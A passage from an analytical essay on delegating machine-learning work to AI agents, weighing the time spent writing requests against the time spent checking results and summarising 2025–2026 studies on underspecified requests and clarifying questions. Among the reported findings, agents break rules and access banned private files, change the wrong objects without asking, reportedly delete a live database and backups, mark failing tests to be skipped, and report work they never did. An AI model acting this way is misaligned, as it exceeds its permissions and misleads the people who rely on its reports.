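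These are minutes of an agent's time, and the dollar figures leave out the cost of running DeepSeek and the grader. No person had to read the roughly 80% of tasks that failed. But people had written the list of defects, chosen the range of difficulty and selected the original tasks, and those decisions applied to all 240 standard attempts. Agents can take over much of the checking when people have set the standard and a computer can apply it.

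### Passing tests and being usable

In August 2025, METR published an early measurement of how much checking remains after an AI agent's code passes tests. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the human programmers' tests. METR's staff read 15 attempts, including four that had passed, and judged that the projects could not have accepted any of them without changes. Common faults were missing tests, missing documentation and poor formatting.

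METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to repair an attempt, or 26 minutes if it passed the tests. The original programmers needed 1.3 hours per task. An attempt that passed the tests would therefore save about 52 minutes, less the time spent specifying the task and finding the faults. METR called the repair times very rough, and the people who estimated them did not maintain the projects.

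Seven months later, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reported a larger study with better reviewers. Four maintainers judged 296 changes written by five models, without being told whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also judged human changes that their projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of those. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that passed the automated tests. On average, the models' success rate was 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' judgement than by the tests. The two studies are not directly comparable, because changes in the later one were much smaller, averaging about 17 lines compared with more than 500 in the earlier one.

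The newest model in the second study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so today's agents may do better. The models also had only one attempt, while a human contributor would have revised the change after a reviewer's comments. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, Cognition's benchmark now grades agents on a maintainer's rubric as well as on hidden tests, so developers can train and select agents for more than passing tests.

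Both METR studies suggest that passing tests is weak evidence that code is usable. If half of the passing changes are unusable, a maintainer still has to read all of them. But many of the faults were violations of a project's conventions, and METR thinks better prompts could prevent many of these. A maintainer who wrote the conventions into an instruction file would spend more time on specification and less on review. The results therefore support the first view, that describing the task is most of the work, almost as well as they support this one.

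Machine learning research often lacks such tests, so an expert may need to read the code to find out whether a plausible number measures what was intended. The tens of hours that PaperBench's graders needed are probably near the upper end of the range for checking time, since few researchers check an agent's work against hundreds of requirements.

### Where the two views disagree

The two views give opposite advice about tasks that are easy to describe and hard to check. A researcher can type "Find out whether any of our benchmark questions are in the training data" in ten seconds. If the agent answers no, the researcher can't tell whether the data is clean or the search was poor without repeating much of the search. If describing tasks is most of the work of delegating, the researcher should delegate this one at once. If checking results is most of the work, they should delegate it only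 when a wrong answer would do little harm or when they can test the search easily, for instance by planting a few known questions in the data.

Explaining the layout, labels and colours one wants in a figure for a paper can take longer than drawing it, but one can see at a glance whether the result is right. Someone worried about specification would draw the figure by hand, while someone worried about checking would send a vague request and pick from five versions.

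The two views also have different implications for repeated work. A researcher who compares warmup lengths on ten datasets specifies the task once and checks ten results. In the earlier example, specifying took 20 minutes and checking took 80. If specification takes most of the researcher's time, reusing instructions should save much of it. If checking does, the saving soon levels off, unless people write reusable checks too. AI systems with better memory and better guesses about what a person wants should likewise save a lot of time on the first view and little on the second.

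Timing people would not by itself show whether checking results takes more work than describing tasks, because review also gets shorter when people stop looking for errors. Some time also counts as both checking and describing. When the researcher realises from the collapsed warmup runs that they should have asked about stability, the time would be recorded as checking, even though it gave them a better specification for the next run.

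## What agents do when a request leaves things out

A shorter request takes less time to write but may lower the chance of a usable result. Researchers call a request underspecified if it leaves open a choice on which the usefulness of the result depends. By the break-even rule, leaving out a detail saves time only if

time to state the detail > fall in the chance of success × time by hand

Suppose a detail takes one minute to decide on and write down. Leaving it out of the request for the 40-minute warmup test saves time only if this lowers the chance of success by less than 2.5 percentage points. For a four-hour task the limit is about 0.4 points, so longer tasks justify more careful requests. Several experiments from 2026 measure how much the success rate falls when requests leave out details, mostly on software and office tasks.

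### How the experiments work

Most of these experiments begin with a complete task and a test of the result. The experimenters remove some information from the request, give agents both the full and shortened requests, and use the original test for both. If agents do worse with the shortened request, the missing information is probably the reason.

This design exaggerates how much brevity hurts performance, because the experimenters remove details they already know to matter. *LHAW*, for example, scores each removable part of a request for how critical it is and how easily an agent could guess it. In ordinary work, people also leave out many details that make no difference or have several acceptable values. And since the test stays the same, an agent that chooses a different but reasonable interpretation fails. The results are therefore closer to the effect of omitting an important detail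 than to the effect of writing less.

*LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks, uses agents' failures on 33 tasks to sort missing information into four categories: goals, constraints, inputs and context. Other studies use different categories. For machine learning research, inputs can count as context, but permissions and the test of success deserve their own categories. An agent can exceed its permissions without spoiling the result, and two people can share a goal but disagree about whether an experiment reached it.

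| What is missing | Example from the warmup test | Can the agent find it by looking? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Whether the team wants the best accuracy or a recipe that still works at another batch size | Rarely, unless someone wrote down why they want to know |
| Context | Which model and dataset to use | Often, from the last launch script, unless several candidates fit |
| Constraint | Five seeds, an unchanged learning rate, at most 60 GPU-hours | Partly. Old runs show the usual number of seeds, but not this week's budget |
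| Permission | Whether the agent may delete old checkpoints (saved copies of a model) to free disk space | Rarely. The computer shows what the agent is able to delete, not what it may delete |
| Test of success | How far a difference must exceed the spread between seeds | Partly. The evaluation script shows the metric, but not the threshold |

### Missing goals, context and rules

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) compared three of these omissions on 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions, transcribing audio and summarising access logs. Each task had one complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints (including permissions) were either ambiguous or missing. Two DeepSeek V4 models, two GPT-5.6 models and GLM-5.3 attempted every version three times with each of four harnesses, the software that gives a model its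 tools and manages its input. This made 20,160 runs, each with a five-minute limit.

A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and obeyed all the rules of the complete version. The first three columns of figures are percentages of runs.

| Version of the request | Completed | Obeyed the rules | Succeeded | Tokens used (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | 106.9 |
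| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 126.7 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 119.5 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 181.1 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 166.0 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 125.9 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 138.1 |

A person couldn't have worked out some of the incomplete goals either. In one task, the complete request asked for the number of lines in a file. The version without a goal said where the file was and what the agent must not do, but not what to produce. The ambiguous version asked for "a suitable summary" of the file, but the line count was still the only right answer. The low scores for goals show that an agent can't know what a user wants without being told, but they don't show how well it would handle a vague request with several acceptable answers.

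When the context was unclear, agents searched for it, which probably explains the extra tokens they used. Huang and colleagues examined one combination, GLM-5.3 with the Codex harness, more closely. With ambiguous context, it consulted irrelevant sources in 61 of 81 runs but still completed the task in 30 of those 61.

Agents that weren't given a rule finished the task as often as agents that were, but they broke the rule. The zero in the last row is partly a result of the test's design. In a meeting-scheduling task, the complete request banned certain private files, and the tools that opened them carried warnings. The version without constraints removed the ban and the warnings and told the agent to use any validation material that looked useful, but the scoring still applied the ban. The ambiguous version is a fairer test. It still prohibited clearly secret material but presented the private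 files as helpful for the final submission. Across all tasks, agents obeyed the rules in fewer than half of the runs with ambiguous constraints.

The models that did best with complete requests did not do best with incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on about 84% of complete requests and 17% of incomplete ones, while DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded on about 82% and 25%. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so a model that stopped to ask instead of guessing lost points. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on incomplete requests also depended heavily on the harness, ranging from 6.9% with one to 24.3% with another. A researcher therefore can't tell from an ordinary benchmark score how much they can safely leave out of a request.

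Success with a vague request was also hard to repeat. When the goal was ambiguous, agents succeeded in at least one of three attempts in 39.7% of cases, but in all three in only 10.8%. With complete requests, the figures were 85.0% and 67.0%. A short prompt that worked on one dataset may therefore fail on others.

### Searching for what the person meant

Deep research agents search the web and the scientific literature and write a report with citations. Wen, Dong and colleagues based the experiment in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (October 2026) on omissions that people had actually made. Three junior researchers used one of these agents for two weeks and rewrote their questions until satisfied with the answers. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information missing from the first. Among those 176 first questions, 45% lacked scope, such as a place, period or population, 37%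 lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, such as which criteria to compare.

Wen, Dong and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks. Each agent's answer still had to satisfy the complete question. These are the average scores, out of 1, on ResearchQA, the benchmark with the largest losses:

| Agent | Complete question | No preferences | No scope | Vague terms | All three changes |
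|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.791 | 0.694 | 0.615 | 0.565 | 0.294 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 0.610 | 0.496 | 0.466 | 0.449 | 0.215 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.840 | 0.763 | 0.681 | 0.624 | 0.334 |

The columns cover somewhat different questions, because not every question contained all three kinds of information. On the other two benchmarks, making all three changes lowered scores by 26% to 53%. Removing preferences alone often had no significant effect.

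Even with all three changes, the share of cited documents that supported the agent's claims stayed at about 50% for DR Tulu and 70% for GPT-5.4. A reader who checked only the citations would therefore not have noticed that the agents were answering a different question.

The agents' searches help explain why. When the question contained less information, fewer of their search terms came from the user and more came from neither the user nor anything the agent had read. The agents also switched topics more often and narrowed their searches less. They found more new documents but did not take more of their later search terms from those documents. Searching the literature can supply facts about the world, but it can't reveal what this particular person wanted to know. In most runs, the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing.

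Whether an omission did harm depended on what the agent assumed instead. One question was about using inhaled tranexamic acid to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of surgery, DR Tulu wrote mainly about people coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Another question was about how methotrexate works in moderate-to-severe eczema. Removing "moderate-to-severe" changed nothing, because the agent discussed such cases anyway. A researcher who asks about warmup without mentioning LoRA might likewise get a well-sourced report about training from scratch.

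### Requests as people wrote them

In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (August 2026) left real requests unaltered, so they did not have to choose what to remove. They collected 163 bug reports and feature requests, averaging 301 words, from 31 software projects, along with the changes that developers eventually made. They interviewed ten experienced engineers about what requests tend to leave out, then used a language model to find such gaps in each request and checked the results by hand. They found an average of 4.5 unstated requirements per task. For example, one report described how importing tab-separated files removed spaces that should have been kept, but it left out the requirement that the import of comma-separated files stay the same.

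Three coding agents, each run with six models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3, attempted every task twice. They solved 31.5% on average, and the best combination of agent and model solved 49.7%. A language model then judged where each failed attempt had first gone wrong. Missed requirements caused failures in 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs, depending on the combination. For most combinations they were the most common kind of failure, ahead of coding errors (7.4% to 37.4%) and planning errors (5.5% to 17.8%).

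These figures probably overstate how much a better request would help. If an agent missed a requirement and also wrote bad code, the failure counted as a missed requirement, because that mistake came first. The researchers also used the finished change to identify the requirements, so some of them may have been one developer's choices. No agent received the missing requirements in writing, so nobody knows how many failures written requirements would have prevented. *SWE-Proof* did measure the effect of a correct specification, which raised an agent's success rate by 9 to 11 points.

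Zhou and colleagues also found that agents missed things they could have looked up. The agents usually understood the purpose and scope of a request, but Claude Code picked up only 54% of the unstated requirements about code structure and naming, and Codex 42%. The agents had access to the project's existing code, which usually shows how its developers organise and name things. In machine learning, an agent might write a new data loader that doesn't record which examples it skipped, even though every other loader in the project does.

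### Naming the right object

In operations work, where people delete files, restart servers and change settings, a wrong guess can do immediate damage. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (July 2026), Ji, Zhang and colleagues tested 69 kinds of operations task. Two of them, archiving a failed model checkpoint and deleting a temporary dataset sample, are routine in machine learning. For each kind, the researchers wrote 32 requests that varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the object, and how much harm a mistake could do. They tested five combinations of three coding agents with Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek V4. The agents could act without human approval.

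When the request named the object exactly and the agent acted, it did the right thing and nothing else 67.9% of the time. When the request used a phrase such as "the old one" that fitted several objects, this success rate fell to 8.6%, and the agent changed a wrong object 75.1% of the time. A vague description of the action lowered the success rate less, from 50.9% to 29.4%. Ji and colleagues conclude that agents can recover from a vaguely worded action if only one object fits, but not from a request that doesn't identify the object.

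When several objects fit the description equally well, an agent can choose the right one only by luck, so the low success rate follows from the experiment's design. How often agents acted is more informative. They still acted in about 60% of the runs with the vaguest descriptions, and they were almost as likely to act when a mistake could damage a shared or live system (64.0%) as when it could not (65.5%). Two of the models were small, and more capable ones may be more careful.

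A request to "archive the failed checkpoint" is clear enough if only one run failed. If three did, the researcher can keep the agent from archiving the wrong one by typing the run's name, which takes a few seconds. Permissions are harder to specify, because the researcher would have to think of everything the agent might touch. Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, in which an agent working on a test system reportedly deleted the live database and its backups. The user had meant the work to stay on the test system, but the instruction did not enforce that limit.

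### Finished but not as the user wanted

An agent can also complete a task and still disappoint the person who asked for it. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent had not carried out a task as the user expected, excluding complaints that an agent wasn't capable of the work. With a language model's help, they identified 6,623 failures in 23 categories.

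In many of these cases, the agent filled a gap in the request badly. One user asked an agent to make failing tests pass without specifying what counted as success, and it marked the tests to be skipped. Another wanted only advice on a document but didn't say whether the agent could edit it, and the agent began rewriting it. A third didn't mention that the project already had an email service and had to review a plan for a new one, although the agent could have found the existing service by looking.

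More detailed requests would not have prevented all of the failures. In 13.0% of them, the agent ignored an explicit instruction, and in 11.5% it departed from the expected course of work, such as a plan the user had approved. These are percentages of the failures people chose to post on Reddit, not of all delegated tasks. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, about a third of whom worked in research, and the failures these users had experienced most often differed from the most common ones on Reddit.

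Survey participants rated the most serious kinds of failure as the hardest to notice. These included taking drastic action without permission and reporting work the agent had not done. Among participants who had experienced the failure they were rating, the most common long-term remedy was to change their instructions. One, having left out a detail, threw away all of the agent's changes and made the correction by hand. That person has since stated the limits of each task explicitly, which adds to the time they spend on specification.

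### Consequences for the first two views

The experiment by Huang and colleagues gives some support to the view that describing a task is most of the work. An ambiguous goal lowered the success rate by 51 points. In the warmup test, a fall of that size would add about 20 minutes of rework on average, compared with the 12 minutes needed to write the entire specification.

The missing information was often very short. It could be a filename, a sentence banning some files, or the words "after a tonsillectomy". The experiments show that a few words can decide whether a task succeeds. They don't show whether finding those words takes long, because the experimenters had the complete version and already knew which words mattered. The three junior researchers, by contrast, discovered what was missing only after reading an entire report, so part of their specification cost was reading time.

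Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) cut the GDPval prompts to 42% of their original length by removing directions to data in the files, suggestions on how to approach the problem, and formatting instructions. GPT-5 did worse with the shortened prompts and struggled mainly to work out the context. Professionals rated 89% of the original prompts as well specified and fewer than 3% as overspecified, so the originals were not unusually detailed. A task takes an average of 404 minutes by hand, so each percentage point of win rate is worth about four minutes. A professional who saves 20 minutes by writing a shorter prompt therefore saves time overall only if the win rate falls by less than five points.

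The second view, that better agents need less written down, holds for information that an agent can look up and that has only one plausible reading, but not for goals and permissions that nobody has recorded. Project conventions fall in between. Agents can often find them but frequently don't, so better agents could help a great deal. Suppose a task has five unstated requirements, all of which matter, and the agent's guesses are independent. An agent that gets each one right 80% of the time gets all five right only 33% of the time. At 95% each, it gets all five right 77% of the time, so a modest improvement in guessing could more than double the number of short requests that succeed.

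### How far the results apply to machine learning

The operations tasks are the most directly relevant to machine learning work, since researchers also delete checkpoints, move datasets and restart jobs. The findings of Zhou and colleagues probably apply to adding features to training code, but they are less relevant to designing an experiment. Deep research reports are like experiments because no automatic test rejects a good answer to the wrong question.

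There is little direct evidence from machine learning work. Only one of the 48 tasks used by Huang and colleagues was to train a model, with LoRA, and agents had just five minutes for it. Research teams often have years of old runs, logs and scripts for an agent to read, so agents may recover more context there than in a small test environment. But mistakes in machine learning can take longer to appear. The coding agents studied by Zhou and colleagues took an average of 8.5 minutes per task, after which tests could show whether they had succeeded. An agent that chooses the wrong dataset for the warmup test could use all 60 GPU-hours before the researcher sees a plot.

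## When clarifying questions save time

An agent that doesn't know which dataset to use can ask the researcher. In the 40-minute warmup example, two rounds of clarification take 8 minutes of the researcher's time, so they save time only if they lower the chance of failure by more than 20 percentage points (8 / 40). The example assumes a 30% chance of failure after both rounds, so the chance without them would have to be above 50%. For a four-hour task, the same 8 minutes save time if they lower the chance of failure by more than 3.3 percentage points.

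A single question saves time if

chance of a wrong guess × chance that a wrong guess ruins the result × time by hand > time to answer

If the agent would guess right nine times out of ten, and any wrong guess would ruin the 40-minute test, a four-minute question takes as much time as it saves on average. An agent that guesses better than that should not ask, and neither should one that remembers the answer from an earlier session, like the assistants that Xu and colleagues tested.

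The four minutes include the time the researcher needs to stop other work, recall what the agent was doing, and get back into the other work afterward. Suppose this interruption takes three minutes and each answer takes one. Answering five questions then takes 8 minutes if they arrive in one message and 20 if they arrive separately.

The formula leaves out elapsed time. If an agent asks a question at 6 p.m. and the researcher answers at 9 a.m., the researcher still spends four minutes on it, but the work has stopped for 15 hours. Eight GPUs reserved for the job would sit idle for a total of 120 GPU-hours, twice the budget of the warmup test. The formula also assumes that the researcher knows the answer. Someone who hasn't yet seen two runs collapse may not know whether they care more about accuracy or stability, and an answer they make up on the spot may be no better than the agent's guess.

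### Whether agents notice the gap

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) set the pattern for most later experiments on clarifying questions. GPT-4o shortened 500 real software issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, removing details such as code snippets and error messages. Agents attempted the full issue, the shortened issue without help, or the shortened issue with a user they could question. GPT-4o also played the user, using the full issue and the locations of the files that needed changing. If the answer wasn't there, it replied that it didn't have the information.

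The study tested Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 3.5, Llama 3.1 70B, Deepseek-v2 and Qwen 3 Coder. All six solved significantly more of the shortened issues when the instructions required them to ask questions, with relative gains of as much as 74%. With questions required, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score on the full issues, and Llama reached 54% of its own.

Without such instructions, the agents almost never asked questions. In a second experiment, each agent received either a full or a shortened issue and could choose whether to ask questions. A neutral prompt said the agent could ask if anything was unclear, and a strong one said that questions were critical to success. The figures are percentages of issues.

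| Model | Neutral: gap missed | Neutral: needless question | Strong: gap missed | Strong: needless question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 | 8 | 18 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81 | 0 | 10 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97 | 0 | 66 | 6 |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31 | 30 | 94 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57 | 46 | 6 | 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

With the strong prompt, only Claude Sonnet 4 caught most of the gaps without asking many needless questions. Claude Haiku 3.5 improved too but still missed about two-thirds of the gaps. Llama mostly asked more questions, whether or not anything was missing. A line in an instruction file telling the agent to ask when unsure may therefore produce good questions, constant questions or none, depending on the model.

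The agents also differed in what they asked. The two Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked roughly four questions per issue, mostly about how the software should behave. Qwen asked roughly six and Deepseek between four and five, including some whose answers were in the code. Deepseek's questions were often so specific that a real user might not have known the answer.

All six models are now old, but newer ones have had similar trouble. Daniel Vaughan's *ClarifyCodeBench and the Clarification Gap* (2026) reports that on a later benchmark of ambiguous coding requests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.29 rounds of questions per task, GPT-5 0.70 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.22. In October, *CONTRA* (2026) used the same benchmark to test agents built on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found that methods that let the model decide whether to ask often miss necessary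 questions. Its own method collects many possible questions, then filters out the unnecessary ones. With a limit of five questions, this method gave all four agents the best balance between asking what was needed and not asking too much.

### How often agents stop in practice

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, an Anthropic study of about 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, found that the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often as tasks became more complex. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as people interrupted it. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, probably because experienced users approve fewer actions in advance and instead step in when something goes wrong.

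Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?* summarises Anthropic's findings on why Claude stops and why people interrupt it. Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%) or to gather diagnostic information (21%). Only 13% of its stops were to clarify a vague request. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context (32%). In some of those cases, the person presumably noticed the gap before the agent did, and a question would have helped.

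Anthropic trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, and Claude Code has a planning mode that encourages questions. Together, these may explain part of the difference from the experiments. Anthropic also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The data include the number of stops and interruptions but not the minutes people spent on them, so they can't show whether the questions saved time.

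### Separating the questions from the code

One reason agents ask too little may be that they have to look for gaps while writing code. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, gave the two jobs to different agents. One reads the record of the work so far and looks for missing information, and the other explores and edits the code. The tasks were again shortened issues from SWE-bench Verified, so the original issues contained the missing details. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.40% of the tasks, while a single agent doing both jobs solved 61.20%.

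Daniel Vaughan's *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026) gives further figures from a June revision. Claude solved 54.80% of the shortened issues when it could not ask questions and 70.40% of the full ones, so the pair of agents recovered nearly all of the loss. The pair asked questions on 68.8% of tasks, averaging about three each time. On the remaining tasks it solved 76.92%, almost the same as the 77.56% solved by the agent that could not ask, so it lost little by not asking there.

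These figures give a rough estimate of when the questions save time. Averaged over all tasks, the pair asked 2.1 questions. If each took four minutes to answer, a person would spend 8.4 minutes per task to raise the success rate by 14.6 points, which would save time overall only on tasks that take more than about 58 minutes by hand. Those 8.4 minutes would save 5.8 minutes of rework on a 40-minute task and 35 minutes on a four-hour task.

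If an interruption takes three minutes and each answer takes one, asking all the questions in one message would lower the break-even point to about 29 minutes. But the pair of agents asked 42% of its questions early in the work and 43% in the middle, so some of them probably depended on what the agents had found by then. The single agent asked 44% of its questions late, after it had committed to an approach.

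Asking more questions did not improve the result. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, reached the same 69.40% with the same arrangement, but it asked questions on 87% of tasks and averaged 8.71 of them. At four minutes each, they would take at least half an hour per task, which would cancel the time saved on most short jobs.

### Rounds and wasted questions

Two other benchmarks measure the length of the conversation as well as its result. Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, turned 750 short programming problems into 2,250 ambiguous ones by removing the goal, removing a technical requirement or replacing a precise term with a vague one. A fixed script answered the agent's questions with prepared replies, such as "Sort it descending" for a question about sort order.

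Li and colleagues tested eleven agents. GPT5-Coder obtained 95% of the missing requirements, on average by turn 1.5 of the conversation, while Qwen2.5-Coder obtained 64%, on average by turn 2.4. GPT5-Coder tended to put all its questions in one message, whereas Qwen2.5-Coder would ask about the data type, wait for the reply, and only then ask about the sort order. A person answering Qwen2.5-Coder would be interrupted more often and still provide fewer of the missing requirements.

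In a separate test, GPT-4o solved 8.94% of the ambiguous problems and 89.02% once it had the missing information. This is an upper limit on what questions can achieve, because the experimenters supplied the information and GPT-4o did not have to find the right questions. The problems were also so short that removing one part often left little to go on. GPT-4o did worst when a vague term such as "clean up" replaced a precise one, solving 6.71%. An agent may notice that a request lacks a metric but miss that "clean up the logs" could mean reformatting or deleting them.

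Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, put a price on the whole conversation. Their benchmark, RegretBench, consists of ambiguous questions and product searches, not coding tasks. Each request has several possible meanings, and the model must work out which one the user has in mind. Its reward is

1 if it identifies the right meaning (otherwise 0) − cost of the text it produces − penalties

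The penalties cover questions that don't help distinguish the possible meanings, questions asked after the meaning is clear, and several other faults. "Regret" is the difference between this reward and the reward of a reference strategy that knows the possible meanings and which questions would separate them.

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout both found the right meaning about 79% of the time, but GPT-4.1 needed an average of 1.2 turns and Llama 4 Scout needed 2.1. At four minutes a turn, the extra questions would take almost four minutes of a person's time per request without improving accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved the largest share of the reference strategy's improvement over answering immediately, but that share was still less than half. The benchmark penalizes models for the tokens they use but not for the user's time, so a researcher who finds interruptions disruptive might rank the models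 differently.

*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur et al.) distinguishes uncertainty about what the user wants from the model's uncertainty about its own predictions. A researcher can settle the first kind by answering a question. For the second, such as whether a 3% warmup will be stable, the agent should run the experiment.

### Users who answer at once

Simulated users reply instantly, and most work from complete, fixed requirements. The GPT-4o user in *Ambig-SWE* is given the full issue, and the requirements in *ClarEval*'s script never change. In *ICAE-Bench* (2026), agents such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 build whole programs from vague requirements and can ask up to 16 questions. A model matches each question to a fixed list of hidden constraints. A researcher who took four minutes to answer each question would spend more than an hour on all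 16.

Ta and colleagues had GPT-5 Nano play the user in every experiment. It was cooperative in the main experiment and vague or contradictory in others. With a vague user, Qwen 3.5 Flash took almost twice as many turns (1.98 instead of 1.07), and its success rate fell from 71% to 67%. Llama 4 Maverick kept its success rate at 77% but took about a quarter more turns. Researchers who are still working out what they want will often give vague or contradictory answers, so these results are probably a better guide to research than those with a cooperative user.

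Simulation can also understate the value of a question, because a script that answers only what the agent asked provides no other missing details. A person asked which data to use might also remember that they forgot to mention the seeds, so one good question could fill several gaps. None of these experiments timed a real person, so the four minutes per round in the calculations above is still an assumption.

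### How long an answer stays useful

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured what happens when an answer arrives late. They took 84 incomplete tasks and automatically inserted the missing information after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the actions an agent would normally need. The agents could not ask, so the experiment tests the value of the answer and not the quality of the question. These are the shares of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded:

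| Missing information | Given at the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, short tool-use tasks | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, short tool-use tasks | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, software tasks | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, software tasks | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

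Gulati and colleagues conclude that an agent must learn the goal within about the first 10% of its work, but can wait until about halfway to ask about inputs, meaning which data or source to use. The conclusion about goals is based on the short tasks, where an agent took only 6 to 20 actions. In the software tasks, agents told the goal near the end still did much better than agents never told it, perhaps because rewriting code is easier than recovering from a wrong series of tool calls. Each group had only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so differences of a few points mean little.

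Gulati and colleagues let agents ask questions in 300 sessions of simulated office work, but the questions came late. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Asking often did not guarantee success, as GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 3% of its sessions and Claude in 11%.

In machine learning work, the number of actions an agent has taken is a poor measure of how much compute it has committed. Launching the warmup runs may be one action out of thirty, yet it uses nearly all the GPU-hours. Before the launch, the agent should ask any question whose answer could change the runs, even if it has already completed half of its actions.

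### Four ways to fill a gap

An agent that notices a gap can ask before starting, ask partway through, or state its assumptions and proceed. It can also deliver a rough version for the researcher to correct, which works even if nobody has noticed the gap. The next table compares these four methods for a five-minute training run and a three-day one. It assumes the researcher takes four minutes to answer a question or make a correction, one to read a list of assumptions, and eight to read a result. The minutes shown exclude the one reading of the final result that every method needs.

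| Method | Researcher's minutes, right guess | Researcher's minutes, wrong guess | Lost from a five-minute run, wrong guess | Lost from a three-day run, wrong guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask first | 4 | 4 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Ask halfway | 4 | 4 | 2.5 minutes | 36 hours |
| State assumptions and proceed | 1 | 5 | Up to 5 minutes | 15 hours, if the researcher reads them the next morning |
| Deliver a rough version | 0 for the short run, 8 for the long one | 12 | 5 minutes | A short trial run |

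When a run takes five minutes, the rough version is the finished run. If the agent guesses right more than two times out of three, delivering that run takes less of the researcher's time than asking first. Listing the assumptions at the top of the result is better still if the guess has more than a one-in-eight chance of being wrong, because the researcher can spot the mistake without studying the plot. The agent can also run both versions instead of asking, if the researcher doesn't mind reading two results.

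Corrections have their own risks. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a simulated user modelled on real coding sessions gives an agent incomplete instructions, inspects its work, and reveals the remaining requirements through criticism. The strongest models solved roughly half as many tasks this way as when they received all the requirements at once. They often got the information they needed but introduced bugs, forgot earlier requirements, or broke working code as the feedback accumulated. One or two corrections to a plot are unlikely to cause much trouble, but a researcher who has made ten may do better to put them into a new specification and start again.

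For a three-day run, a few minutes of the researcher's time matter much less than the training that a wrong guess would waste. If the researcher would give up four hours of their own time to avoid losing the run, a four-minute question is worth asking even if the agent is 98% sure of the answer. The agent should put all its questions in one message before launching, and preferably before the researcher goes home.

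If the researcher has already left, starting work can be better than waiting for an answer. An agent that asks at 6 p.m. and waits until 9 a.m. loses 15 hours whatever the answer is, while one that writes down its assumptions and starts training loses that time only if it guessed wrong. The second agent therefore finishes sooner on average, but it risks wasting 120 GPU-hours on eight processors. This works only if nobody else needs the processors and the researcher can stop the run and undo its effects, so an agent that isn't sure which checkpoints it may delete should wait.

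A short trial before the launch helps with questions the researcher can't yet answer. Its results take eight minutes to read and may reveal a wrong dataset, an unhelpful plot or a missing measurement, but they won't show that a run will collapse on the second day. If a run does collapse, the agent has good reason to ask then whether to restart it, since nobody could have answered that question earlier. The agent can save a checkpoint of the failed run and keep the other runs going while it waits for a reply.

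## When dividing a task into pieces saves time

A researcher can also limit the work wasted when an agent guesses wrong by delegating a project in smaller pieces. A single script is easier to describe and check than a whole project, and if the agent gets it wrong, the researcher redoes only that script. But somebody has to decide how to divide the project, specify what each piece must pass to the others, and combine the results.

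### A 300-minute project

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many support tickets they need for fine-tuning. Building the experiment by hand would take 300 minutes, 60 for each of five pieces: a loader that reads and cleans the tickets, a training script, an evaluation script, a launcher for the sweep (a set of runs that differ in one setting, here the number of tickets), and a plotting script. The numbers below are invented and show minutes of human time.

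| | Delegated whole | Five separate pieces | Five pieces that depend on one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing | 0 | 40 | 90 |
| Specification | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Checking | 60 | 25 | 25 |
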